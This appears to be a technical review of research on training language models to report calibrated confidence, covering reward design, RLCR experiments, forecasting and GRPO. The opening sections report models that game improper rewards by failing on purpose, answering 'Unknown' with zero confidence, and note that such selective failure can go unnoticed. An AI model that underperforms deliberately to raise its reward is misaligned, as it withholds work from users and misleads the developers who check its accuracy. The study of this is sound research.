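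The doubled Brier reward made the model fail more selectively. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions but 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, since more of the hard questions have a chance of success below 50%. The model probably still got some hard questions right because it knew the answers without the documents. The log reward, which favors deliberate failure when the chance of success is below 65%, reduced accuracy more at every level of difficulty. By the end of training, models sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0.

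"Unknown" may be a good answer to a question with missing documents. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should then say with full confidence that it lacks the information, or guess with confidence near zero. But the model also gave up on some easy questions for which it had both documents, so it was not only admitting that information was missing.

On DeepMath, both the log reward and the doubled Brier reward wiped out accuracy, which the incentive to give up can't fully explain. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem would earn an average of 0.72 points from the doubled Brier reward by trying and zero by giving up. With correctness-only training, accuracy on the easiest third of the problems was 53%, so at least some of them were probably worth trying. The model probably learned to give up on nearly every problem, and once it stopped producing right answers, training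 had none to reinforce.

Selective failure can be hard to notice. On BigMath, reinforcement learning with the correctness-plus-log reward raised accuracy from 25% to 63%. A developer who saw only this rise would think training had gone well. Training with the correctness-only reward reached 67%, and most of the difference came from medium and hard problems.

### Hackable rewards that did little harm

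Models do not always fail on purpose when doing so would increase their reward. The doubled Brier reward left accuracy almost unchanged on BigMath, even on the hard problems, where accuracy was only 32% and giving up should often have earned more reward. The doubled Brier and log rewards also did little damage on the ordinary HotpotQA questions, but fewer of those were hard enough for failure to earn more.

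Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with correctness plus log. They first used an artificial task in which a model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. The prompt allowed an answer of −1 with confidence 0 if the model was very unsure. After training with the log reward, the model gave this answer nearly every time and was never right. When trained with correctness minus Brier instead, it was right 34% of the time and its ECE was 0.02.

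When they used the log reward on HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for correctness minus Brier, and they saw no sign of hacking. However, they had removed needed paragraphs from many training questions but not from these test questions, so a model that answered wrongly on purpose only when paragraphs were missing could have passed this test. Average accuracy on six other datasets was close to that of the correctness-only model, which suggests any hacking was limited.

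Damani and colleagues think that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. Their model had 7 billion weights, compared with 3 billion for Tan and colleagues' main model. Chance may also matter, because training can't reinforce the answer "Unknown" with confidence 0 until the model happens to write it.

The log reward with a weight of 0.19 did not reduce accuracy, although its formula gives a higher expected reward for failing on purpose when the chance of success is small enough. The models could not state a confidence low enough for this to happen. The lowest confidence counted as 1/202, and the exact weight was 1/ln 202, so a right answer at that confidence received 1 − (ln 202)/(ln 202) = 0. A wrong answer there received −0.0009, slightly less, so failing on purpose gained nothing. Wu and colleagues derived essentially the same reward from abstention thresholds by giving most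 weight to thresholds near 0 and 100% and cutting off the extremes.

The small weight also reduces the penalty for misstating confidence to about a fifth. On hard BigMath problems, the model trained with this weight was overconfident by 30 points, compared with 14 for the doubled Brier reward and 6 for the full log reward.

### A safe reward that lowered accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid meets all the conditions for a safe reward, but it led to much lower accuracy on DeepMath than correctness-only training did. Accuracy was 33% instead of 53% on easy problems, 23% instead of 39% on medium ones, and 29% instead of 42% on hard ones. On the other datasets, it was at most about 2.5 points lower.

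One possible reason is that the hybrid gives little reward for attempting hard problems and a severe penalty for confident errors. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.05 points, compared with 0.09 under correctness minus Brier. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points instead of 0.98. Models are usually very overconfident when training begins, so they would receive many of these large penalties before learning to lower their confidence. The theorems establish which behavior earns the highest expected reward, but not whether training will lead to it.

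### Rewards that favor overconfidence or underconfidence

Safe rewards can also differ in which errors of confidence they punish more. Correctness minus Brier, like the Brier score itself, punishes overstatement and understatement equally. Tan and colleagues built two families of safe rewards, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, that make one kind of error cheaper than the other. The number k controls how far each reward departs from correctness minus Brier. In the table, the costs are for a model with a 70% chance of being right, and the last two columns show results on BigMath:

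| Reward | Cost of saying 50% | Cost of saying 90% | Overconfidence after training (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0.53 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 18 | 0.67 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | −4 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 1 | 0.85 |

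A model that could calculate its exact chance of being right would report it under every reward except correctness-only. Real models can only estimate that chance, and an unsure model earns more reward by erring in the direction with the smaller penalty. The results mostly follow the expected order, except that the hybrid reward should have produced the least confident model and did not. Accuracy was between 66.7% and 67.7% for every reward in the table.

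Both the direction of the bias and the strength of the penalties change down the table. In this example, Overconfidence-1000 punishes both kinds of error only 10% to 15% as much as correctness minus Brier does. Much of the remaining overconfidence may therefore come from the weak penalties rather than from the difference between them. The steady rise in AUROC also suggests that models trained with stronger penalties learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better.

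### One confidence for every question

On BigMath, the model trained only for correctness was about 99% confident on both easy and medium problems, though it got 95% of the easy ones and 75% of the medium ones right. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern on HotpotQA, where almost all confidences were between 90% and 100% and AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

A constant confidence can also be perfectly calibrated, as Ada's 60% was. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it always says 60%, its ECE is zero, and its average reward under correctness minus Brier is 0.6² = 0.36. If it says 90% on the first half and 30% on the second, its ECE is still zero, but its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45.

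The reward for telling questions apart is therefore 0.09, which is the variance of the chances of success. It is much smaller when questions are similar in difficulty. With chances of 65% and 55%, it is only 0.0025, which random variation in the rewards could easily hide during training. A training set with a wide range of difficulty should therefore make discrimination easier to learn, and removing documents from some of the questions, as both research teams did, helps to widen that range.

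### Learning the grader's mistakes

In these calculations, p is the chance that the answer is right, but the reward depends on whether the grader accepts it. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, its chance of acceptance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.812. A proper scoring rule would therefore train it to report 81% confidence, which is 9 points too low. A lenient grader would cause overconfidence. If it accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, a model with a 30% chance of being right would be trained to report 44%.

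A reward of correctness minus the Brier score still favors the answer the grader is most likely to accept. If the grader repeatedly makes the same mistake, that answer may not be the one most likely to be true.

The graders in these experiments were simple programs. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Tan and colleagues accepted an answer if it shared enough words with the reference, so a wrong answer could pass if it differed in only one important word. For two of their models, the prompt listed "ambiguities in answer or grading" among the reasons for uncertainty, so these models were partly predicting whether the grader would accept their answers, as well as whether the answers were true.

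Both teams tried to reduce grading errors by choosing questions that a program could check. Damani and colleagues found that errors in grading mathematics could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues removed most yes-or-no and multiple-choice problems from DeepMath because the reference answers were often formatted inconsistently.

Testing the model with the same grader would not reveal this kind of error. In the first example, the grader would accept 81% of the answers and the model's confidence would also be 81%, so its ECE would be zero. To find the 9-point gap, someone would have to check a sample of the answers more reliably, such as by having experts read them.

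## Training models for correctness and calibration together

A joint reward trains a model both to answer correctly and to state its confidence honestly. In tests by Damani and colleagues, expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03 after joint training and 0.37 after correctness-only training, while accuracy stayed within a point. Later results are mostly similar, although one model lost 7 points of accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, joint training usually removes between a third and three-fifths of a model's original calibration error, and it can leave the model underconfident on easy questions.

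### The RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its reward is correctness minus the Brier score, so a model has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that could predict text but was not yet good at following instructions.

The prompt asks the model to reason about the question, give an answer, analyze what could be wrong with it, and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. For HotpotQA, it also tells the model to be specific about its doubts and mention other approaches that might lead to different answers.

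One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The original model, the correctness-only model and the RLCR model all named the wrong person. The original model stated 95% confidence and the correctness-only model 100%. The RLCR model wrote that the person it had named was not well known in the field, and stated 25% confidence.

The researchers compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence from the correctness-only model. The simplest was to add a sentence after its answer asking for a number from 0 to 100. They also averaged the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The strongest alternative was a classifier, a second model of the same size that read each question and solution and predicted whether the answer was right. This method requires training and running two large models.

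| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness-only, asked for confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness-only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Correctness-only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
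| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after imitation training | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The researchers trained one set of models on HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics columns show averages over three test sets. On HotpotQA, many of RLCR's confidences were between 40% and 80%, and answers with higher confidence were right more often. Its low ECE there therefore did not come from repeating the overall success rate, which is how Ada reached a low ECE in the quiz.

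On mathematics, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones much better than RLCR did. Damani and colleagues noticed that RLCR's analyses of mathematical solutions were vague and rarely mentioned particular steps. They therefore had DeepSeek-R1 write critiques of 500 solutions, and trained Qwen to imitate the critiques before applying RLCR. This raised AUROC to 0.78, level with the classifier's, but the resulting model had trouble on other subjects.

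### What the written analysis adds

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes, so either could explain the improvement. To separate them, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis during testing, and told the correctness-only model to write one:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on unseen datasets | Tokens per HotpotQA reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
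| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness-only, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness-only, without analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

Most of the gain in calibration comes from the reward. Asking an overconfident model to list its doubts barely changes its confidence, while the RLCR model keeps most of its calibration without listing any. However, the RLCR model listed doubts throughout its training, so the comparison can't show how well the reward would work if the model had never done so.

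The analyses contain useful information, at least for small classifiers. The researchers trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether answers were right, some from solutions alone and others from solutions with an analysis. The analysis helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It made little difference at 7 billion, apparently because a classifier of that size could find a solution's weak points without it.

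### Contradictory answers

A model can be well calibrated on average and still contradict itself. Suppose it answers the same question about a film's director four times, naming Fellini twice with 70% confidence and Visconti twice with 60%. At most one of them directed the film, but the two confidence levels add up to 130%.

Damani and colleagues checked for this by sampling several answers to each question, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On datasets it had not trained on, they often exceeded 100%, so the model could be highly confident in two incompatible answers. The model trained only for correctness had totals much further above 100%.

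Random variation in the numbers doesn't explain this. When the model analyzed one fixed answer repeatedly, its confidence usually changed little. Its confidence varied more when it solved the question afresh each time. Each solution seems to raise the model's confidence in the answer it reaches, and that confidence doesn't account for the other answers the model might have reached.

### Several answers in one reply

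One remedy is to train the model to give several different answers in a single reply, each with its own confidence. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. If a question has only one right answer, a format reward also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%.

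They tested this on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be acceptable, on HotpotQA questions with needed documents missing, and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. For comparison, they sampled three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR:

| Three separate replies → one reply with three answers | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per question | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
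| Accuracy of a single answer | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| ECE of a single answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Tokens for three answers | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |

The single answer in the right-hand figures is the first one listed. Its accuracy fell by 12 points on the medical cases, perhaps because the reward counts right answers in any position, so it doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first.

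Calibration became worse on HotpotQA. Fewer than 30% of the sets of three answers contained the right one, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. But the model strongly tended to make them add up to exactly 100%, and training did not change this. Puri and colleagues had given the model a way to avoid contradictions, but it did not learn to allow for the possibility that all three answers were wrong.

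### Using confidence to choose between answers

A common way to make a model more accurate is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence can improve this vote. Suppose a model answers "Oslo" three times with 30% confidence and "Bergen" twice with 60% confidence. Oslo wins the unweighted vote 3 to 2, but Bergen wins the weighted vote 1.2 to 0.9.

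Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting on average across seven datasets. It was also more accurate than either picking the single most confident answer or weighting votes by the probability the model gave to its text. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model on mathematics with the same reward, and likewise found that using its confidence to choose answers worked better than plain voting.

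Good calibration does not guarantee this benefit. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, with 50% confidence both times. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose between the answers. Confidence helps in voting only if it differs between answers to the same question, and a model can be calibrated just by recognizing which questions are hard.

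Users can also set a confidence threshold and ignore any answer below it. RLCR's reward already measures how well this works, because the reward is proportional to the average result over all thresholds, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also shows.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

The joint reward is highest for the most accurate answer with an honest confidence, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training has trouble improving accuracy and calibration at once. Suppose a model's replies to one question have an average confidence of 80% but are right 60% of the time. One way to lower the average is to make the most confident replies rarer, but this reduces accuracy if those replies are right more often than the others. The paper proves that, under these conditions, a small training step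 that improves calibration works against one that improves accuracy.

The proof does not describe RLCR very well, because it compares average confidence with average accuracy, but RLCR scores each reply separately. If a model always states 90% confidence, its Brier penalty is much smaller for a right answer than for a wrong one, so the calibration part of the reward also favors right answers, even if the model is overconfident.

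Training for calibration can conflict with training for correctness when confidence is low. At a stated confidence of q, RLCR's reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. This gap is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.4 at 20%, compared with 1 under correctness-only training. Once a model has learned to be unsure about hard problems, the joint reward may therefore be less effective at teaching it to solve them. GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards within each group would partly offset this.

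Ma and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B partly fit this pattern. Compared with a correctness-only model that also had to state its confidence, RLCR was 2 or 3 points more accurate on three easier sets of competition mathematics. On the two hardest sets, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, it was 7 and 4 points less accurate. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so a 7-point difference is about two problems.

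Their own method, DCPO, assigns credit separately, so that correctness affects only the reasoning and answer, and calibration affects only the confidence. Average accuracy on the five sets was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, while ECE was almost the same, at 0.128 for DCPO and 0.139 for RLCR. When the researchers kept DCPO's rewards but let the whole reply share the credit, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result is better evidence for separate credit than the comparison with RLCR, because the rewards stayed the same.

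However, DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. Its target is a weighted average of whether the reply was right and the share of replies in the group that were right, and the penalty is the absolute distance from that target. Suppose 70% of the replies are right and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 85% for right replies and 35% for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish right replies from wrong ones minimizes its average penalty by always reporting 85%, which is 15 points too high. With a squared penalty, the best report would be 70%.

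Training for correctness first and calibration afterwards seems to work less well than training for both together. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained only for correctness, then trained only its analysis and confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 and its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that correctness-only training may leave too little variety in a model's replies for it to learn from in the second stage.

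### Rating the reasoning as well as the answer

A reader can't tell from a single confidence number which step of a solution is doubtful. Wu and colleagues therefore trained some versions of their model to state a confidence for every step, although their grader checked only the final answer. The confidence in the answer was the product of the step confidences in one version and the lowest of them in another.

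If the confidence in an answer is the product of the confidences in its steps, ten steps at 80% each give a wrong answer a reasonable 11%, even though every step looks fairly safe. If it is the minimum, at least one step has to receive the 11%, which encourages the model to find the weak point. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training. The product gave better calibration for whole answers.

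*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead trains models to state one confidence in their reasoning and another in their answer. It subtracts two penalties from RLCR's reward. The first applies when the answer is right and grows with the gap between the two confidences. The second applies when the answer is wrong and grows with confidence in the reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and its accuracy was 1.7 points higher. On unseen datasets, its ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR.

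Some of this improvement may come from lower confidence rather than better self-monitoring, because the extra penalties reward understating confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 63% confidence in its answer. Understating confidence helps on questions where models are overconfident.

Lee and Lee's test of each penalty alone also supports this. A model can avoid the penalty on wrong answers entirely by always rating its reasoning at 0%. Yet this penalty alone lowered ECE on unseen datasets from 0.20 to 0.15, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.53.

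### Does accuracy suffer?

The table compares training on correctness alone with training on correctness minus the Brier score, on subjects similar to the training data. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.

| Study and model | Trained on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
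| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Damani and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% → 54.7% | 0.43 → 0.07 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
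| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons, by less than a point in six of them. Most of these differences mean little individually. On HotpotQA, for instance, Damani and colleagues give a margin of error of about 3 points for each model's accuracy. But so many small drops suggest that the joint reward slightly lowers accuracy, even though the comparisons share models and data and so aren't fully independent.

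The 7-point loss for Llama is too large to dismiss, and nobody has explained it. The model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, but it is the only such model in these comparisons so far, so they can't show whether that caused the loss. RLCR also did worse on programming in Ma and colleagues' tests. Its accuracy on one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for correctness-only training.

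Asking a model to state its confidence can itself lower its accuracy. Ma and colleagues' model trained only for correctness got 60.4% of the mathematics problems right when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR's accuracy was almost 4 points below the first figure and about 1 point below the second. DCPO matched the first figure.

Wu and colleagues are the exception. Their model gained 3 points on BeyondAIME, which has only 100 very hard problems, 5 points on the 2024 AIME and 1 point on the 2025 AIME. These tests are small, so the gains may be due to chance, but there is no sign that accuracy fell.

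### Does discrimination improve too?

AUROC rose in all ten comparisons, unlike in most experiments on people. However, in eight of the ten, the correctness-only model was easy to improve on because its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53, close to chance.

Token probabilities are a tougher comparison, since they come from the same models without confidence training. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA tests, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69. On mathematics, the two were equal, at 0.76 in Lee and Lee's tests of Qwen3-8B and 0.75 in Ma and colleagues' tests. In these cases, RLCR seems to have taught the models to state the confidence that their token probabilities already reflected. It still improved calibration, because the token probabilities were much too high. RLCR did much better on Damani and colleagues' mathematics tests, where token probabilities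 were nearly useless.

Training does not always improve discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines a case in which training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's confidences were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Training changes the probability of a number in proportion to how often the model already writes it, so a model that almost never writes 30% learns to do so very slowly. It can still lower its average error by moving between a few high values.

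CalibSFT adds a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result (1 or 0). The model trains equally on every target value, so it gets used to writing low numbers as well as high ones. It learns to copy the reasoning only from correct answers. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement-learning methods, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed similar.

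*CALIBER* (2026) reports a related problem with models that state a confidence both before and after they reason. If both kinds of training start together, the early confidences collapse to a few values and never recover. Its method therefore trains the early confidence first.

### How much of the gain survives on new subjects?

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other datasets:

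| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness-only → RLCR | ECE, original model | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% → 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62% → 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91% → 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40% → 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
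| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 39% → 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% → 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Average | 54% → 56% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut average ECE to about half the original model's, whereas correctness-only training raised it. RLCR also transferred better than the classifier, whose average AUROC was 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR benefits from using one model to both answer and estimate confidence, having that model reason about uncertainty, and making it keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve. RLCR's small advantage in average accuracy comes almost entirely from the two mathematics sets.

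The models trained on mathematics transferred less well. RLCR's average ECE on five other datasets was 0.25, down from 0.45 for the original model, and its AUROC was 0.60. The version that had first imitated DeepSeek-R1's critiques was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness.

Most of that loss came from formatting errors. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer, as if every question were a mathematics problem. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

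Lee and Lee found that RLCR reduced ECE on unseen datasets by 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, 35% for Qwen3-8B and 36% for Llama, relative to the original models. AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.53 to 0.54, from 0.65 to 0.66 and from 0.61 to 0.64, respectively. In these tests, the training carried over mostly as lower confidence, much as in the experiments on people.

Results on individual datasets also fit this explanation. On CommonsenseQA, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an ECE of 0.30 although it got 91% of the questions right, so it must have been mostly underconfident. On SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, it must have been mostly overconfident. If nearly all the calibration error on each dataset was in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a gap of 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points. Its best result was on TriviaQA,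 where its accuracy of 61% was almost the same as on HotpotQA. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees likewise did well on a new test that happened to be as hard as their last training round.

Confidence also responds too little to difficulty within a single subject. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that after RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

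Wu and colleagues tested a model on questions further from its training data, going from competition mathematics to the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The 4-billion-weight model answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Joint training cut its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, compared with 0.56 for Gemini. An error of 0.46 at 6% accuracy implies an average confidence of around 50%. Users who took the model's confidence scores literally would still trust far too many of its answers, but they could now use the scores to find the answers most worth checking.

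## Training models on forecasts of uncertain events

A model that forecasts real events can't improve its score by failing on purpose, because it can't affect the outcomes. The main difficulty is noise, since an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Training with proper scoring rules has nevertheless improved models' Brier scores and typically cut ECE by between 30% and 60%. The standard form of GRPO, a common training algorithm, undoes this benefit by rewarding extreme forecasts. Even well-trained models have usually forecast less accurately than betting markets.

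### A small model trained on Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained an open reasoning model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. A share in an event pays $1 if it happens, so the share's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. The test questions included whether Southampton would win a football match and whether Apple would launch a new iPhone on a given day.

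For each question, the researchers picked a random date before the market closed, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the reply contained no readable probability. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and saw each one only once because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes.

The researchers changed GRPO by removing a division step, explained below. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and doesn't divide. They then added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles, along with penalties for gibberish and for forecasts without an explanation. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, with missing forecasts counted as 50%:

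| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models did better than o1, a much larger model that was among the best in early 2025. The ReMax model's lead was only just statistically significant and may be partly due to combining seven forecasts. The model trained with GRPO without division had a lead that was not quite significant.

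The market did much better than any model, but calibration explains little of the difference. If ReMax's calibration errors were about the same size at every level of probability, they added only about 0.062², or 0.004, to its Brier score. Its score was 0.039 worse than the market's, so most of the difference probably came from less informative forecasts.

The model's forecasts still seem to have contained some information that the market prices didn't. In a simulation that bought one share on every question and allowed a cent for costs, ReMax made $52 on bets costing $433, while o1 made $39. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won about 12 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

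### Keeping the answers out

Researchers train forecasting models mostly on past events, because waiting for new outcomes is slow. With past events, however, there is a risk that the answers will leak into the information given to the model. Leaked answers inflate test scores. In training, they would also teach the model to make nearly certain forecasts, so it would be overconfident when forecasting without them.

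The choice of questions can leak information even if every article has the right date. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign by December. That question can have resolved by June only if the minister resigned, so the collection will contain too many questions like it that resolved "yes". Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also made sure every test forecast came after all the training questions had resolved, and used another model, OpenAI's o3, to flag headlines that revealed later events.

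Models that search the web need stricter controls. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) blocked prediction-market sites, dropped pages dated after the forecast, and had Claude Haiku judge whether each remaining result revealed the answer. They used only questions with forecast dates after the model's release, so it could not have learned the outcomes in its original training.

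The surest way to prevent outcomes from leaking to the model is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 such questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and rewards them when the outcomes are known. The disadvantage is the delay between forecast and reward.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division can make a proper score improper, but the subtraction does not.

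Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half of the model's replies say 70% and the other half say 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score:

| | Event happens (70% chance) | Event doesn't happen (30% chance) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | – |
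| 90% relative to the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same after division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training correctly makes a reply of 90% less likely. That reply scores better than one of 70% when the event happens, which is most of the time, but when the event doesn't happen, it scores worse by a margin four times as large. The division makes the two margins equal, so training favors the reply that scores better more often, which is 90%. Forecasters competing for a prize based on rank have the same incentive to exaggerate.

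*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that the division leads a model to report when groups are large. The formula divides the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here that gives 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 for "happens" and 0.3/0.16 = 1.875 for "doesn't happen", so training pushes the model toward 17.5/(17.5 + 1.875), or about 90%, instead of 70%.

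The target also moves as the model learns. If the replies are all close to some probability m, then for any smooth proper score

target odds ≈ true odds × m/(1 − m)

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). When the replies are near 50%, the second factor is 1 and the target is the correct 70%. Once the replies reach 70%, the target becomes 84%, and at 90% it becomes 95%. The model keeps chasing a more extreme target until it is nearly certain. If the true chance is below 50%, it ends up near zero instead.

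The problem arises because all replies in a group share one outcome. When a model answers a quiz question, a group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the division then scales their rewards by the same factor.

### Experiments with and without the division

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this overconfidence in two experiments that used the log score as the reward. In the first, a very simple artificial model predicted yes-or-no outcomes for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. After training with standard GRPO, the model gave the highest available probability to every category above 50% and the lowest to every category below it.

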